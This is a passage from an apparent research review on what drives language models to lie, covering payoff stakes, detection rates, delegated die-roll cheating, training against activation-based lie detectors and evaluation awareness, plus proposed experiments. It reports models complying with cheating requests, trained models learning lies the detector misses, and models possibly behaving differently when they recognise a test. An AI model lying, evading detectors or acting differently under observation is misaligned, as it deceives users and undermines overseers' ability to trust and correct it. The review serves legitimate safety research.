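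*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) reports average lying rates of 54% to 68% for four models that announced an action publicly and then chose what to do. The prompt told each model to maximise its outcome, so a model that broke its promise was partly following instructions. The paper sorts lies by whether they raise the liar's payoff and whether they harm the group, but again not by how much the liar gains.

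An experimenter can vary the size of the stakes alone by multiplying every payoff by the same number. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) did this with multipliers of 0.1, 1 and 10 in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. It found that Claude 3.5 Haiku responded weakly and inconsistently. The same method could test whether stakes affect lying, but this study measured only cooperation.

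### Delegating a die roll

Language models have also done the die-roll task on people's behalf. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid people between 1 and 6 cents for each of ten reported rolls. In the first study, some of the 597 participants reported the rolls themselves, while others instructed a machine to do it.

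People cheated more when their instructions to the machine could be less explicit. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. About 75% asked for honest reports when they had to specify what the machine should report for each roll, about half when they chose example data to train it, and only about 15% when they set a dial between maximum accuracy and maximum profit. A second study, in which people could decide whether to delegate, gave similar results. The stakes were the same throughout, so the results support the idea that people cheat more when they can avoid putting the lie into words, one of the rival explanations for the San Diego mind game.

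In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, and both people and language models carried them out. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed 98% of the requests for full cheating, and Llama 3.3 followed 79%. The models were less compliant in a similar task about declaring taxable income, at about 60%. Across both tasks, human agents followed about 25% to 40% of such requests, even though refusing cost them money. The most effective safeguard was an explicit ban on misreporting, added at the end of the user's instructions.

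These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the rates may not apply to current ones. The experiment also provides little evidence about how models respond to stakes, because the person giving the instructions kept the winnings and Köbis and colleagues didn't vary the payment. The models' high rate of cheating shows that they obeyed a request, whereas participants in an ordinary cheating game decide to lie without being asked.

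### Changing the reward in training

Cundy and Gleave trained small Llama models on questions that each had a truthful and a deceptive answer. A detector used the original model's internal activations to flag likely lies. The model being trained received a reward of 2 for an undetected lie, 1 for the truth and −1 for a detected lie. Cundy and Gleave kept these rewards fixed and varied the share of lies that the detector caught, so the experiment tests the effect of observability.

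If the detector caught every lie with the same probability $p$, lying would earn more than the truth when

$$2(1-p) - p > 1,$$

or when $p$ is below one-third. The models trained with GRPO lied well above that point. With a detector that caught 57% of the lies in the original data, one model lied in 93% of its answers. With a detector that caught 95%, another lied in 8%. The switch came at a detection rate of roughly 70% to 75%.

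The simple threshold fails because some lies were more likely to be detected than others. Training favoured the lies that the detector missed, so the trained models faced a much lower chance of detection than the original 57%. The reward model also learned from noisy comparisons between answers, so the reward gap between a lie and the truth may not have been exactly 1.

The training method affected how lying changed with the detector's accuracy. When Cundy and Gleave also trained models with DPO (direct preference optimisation), which learns from a fixed set of answers instead of the model's own attempts, lying increased gradually as the detector got worse and stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates. Under GRPO, a stronger KL penalty kept models honest even when the detector caught only about 68% of lies, which is consistent with the formula for staying close to an honest reference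 policy.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) varied whether the reward favoured honesty or the business goal. The untrained model deceived in 51% of dialogues (95% interval 44% to 58%). Training it on example dialogues, with a reward that favoured honesty, reduced this to 40%. Rewards that favoured the business goal raised it by at most 8 percentage points, and none of the increases was statistically clear. The interval is as wide as about 200 dialogues would give, so the experiment could easily have missed a real increase of 8 points.

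The experiments by Bottman and Oblomkov and by Mohamadi and colleagues varied the size of a reward or penalty, and behaviour changed with it. But no published experiment appears to have varied the gain from a lie and the chance of detection independently in the same training set-up.

### Is recognising a test like fearing exposure?

*Evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, may be the closest equivalent to a person's concern about exposure. Ozer and Nti saw an example in their pilot study, where some chat accounts kept a memory of earlier conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded, "Is this connecting to your reward hacking paper?" They therefore excluded accounts with memory from the main experiments.

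Evaluation awareness could hide the effect of stakes, much as Kajackaite and Gneezy think concern about exposure does. A model might be more willing to lie for larger sums, but also more likely to suspect that a prompt offering a huge sum is a test. If training has made the model more honest in tests, its rate of lying could stay flat as the stated reward grows. Claude Opus 5 deceived less as inducements accumulated, which would fit this explanation, but Xu and colleagues didn't measure whether the model recognised a test.

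The comparison is limited because a student who worries about exposure still believes the $50 is real, while a model that recognises a test may treat the money, and any victim, as fictional. Recognising the test could make the model more honest, because tests often check for honesty, or less honest, because a lie in a fictional setting harms nobody. A model can also expect an audit without thinking it is in a test, since companies audit ordinary work. Exposure may have no later consequences for the model unless developers use the transcript for training or restrict the model because of it.

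Researchers can look for evaluation awareness in a model's written reasoning, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Some companies release only summaries of the reasoning, so two figures in the last column of the auditor table are minimums.

A model also can't play a real mind game if others can read its reasoning. In *Lying to Win*, the model had to write its secret object in a labelled field. Removing that field wouldn't make the choice private, because a developer can rerun the conversation or examine the model's internal activations. A model that writes nothing down may also never have chosen an object, so there may be no truth for its answer to contradict. Experimenters could tell the model that nobody will read its reasoning, but this would test only how it responds to a promise of privacy.

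### A test that separates stake from observability

Nobody appears to have given a language model the same task while varying both the stated reward and the stated chance of detection over several levels. A fairly simple experiment could do this. An agent would call a tool that returns a random number from 1 to 6, then report the number. Reporting a 5 would earn a stated sum for the company that runs the agent, and any other report would earn nothing. The prompt would also state the percentage of reports that the company checks against its records and the fixed penalty for a false report.

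The experimenters would change only the sum ($0, $1, $5, $20, $50 or $1,000) and the checking rate (0%, 10%, 50% or 100%). Because they would know every draw, they could count lies directly. The $0 condition would show how often the agent misreports by mistake or for reasons other than the reward. If a stated risk of exposure weakens the agent's response to larger sums, as the exposure explanation proposes for people, lying should rise more steeply with the sum when the company checks nothing.

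A test of how stakes affect lying would need a new conversation for each decision. Ozer and Nti found that a sentence about pressure made models much more impatient in choices between smaller immediate and larger delayed payments. The effect was 4.5 times as large when the sentence came in a follow-up to the same questions as when it opened a new conversation. If a model is offered $1 and then $50 in the same conversation, the change itself might likewise prompt a different answer.

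The sample could be far larger than in human experiments. Consider the four groups formed by a low or high stake and no checking or certain checking. Detecting a 5-point difference between the two effects of the stake, with an 80% chance of success, takes at most

$$n = \left(\frac{2.8}{0.05}\right)^2 \approx 3{,}100$$

conversations per group. Ozer and Nti's 600 episodes cost $14.23, so the 12,500 conversations would cost about $300 at the same rate. Repeating one prompt thousands of times would reveal little about other prompts, however. The experimenters would need many different scenarios, each tested at every stake and checking rate.

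The experimenters would also need tasks on which the model sometimes lies. The two Claude models never cheated in Ozer and Nti's 240 episodes, so a flat response from them would not show whether stakes affect lying. Sums that fit ordinary business tasks would make the larger stakes look less artificial. The experimenters could then compare how often the model's reasoning mentions a test at each stake. If those mentions rise with the sum, a flat rate of lying would be as hard to interpret as it is in the human cheating game.

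A second experiment could change the actual rewards. Suppose a detected lie costs 10 units of reward and the trainer checks answers at random, so that no style of lie is safer than another. The threshold rule makes these predictions:

| Extra reward for a lie | No checks | 15% of answers checked | 30% of answers checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lies | Honest | Honest |
| 2 | Lies | Lies | Honest |
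| 4 | Lies | Lies | Lies |

The trainer should not divide rewards by their standard deviation, because that can erase the differences the experiment is meant to test. Each of the nine conditions would need several training runs, each starting from a model that already lies occasionally. After training, the experimenters could state new rewards and checking rates in the prompt to see whether the model's lying changes with them or stays at the rate it learned in training.
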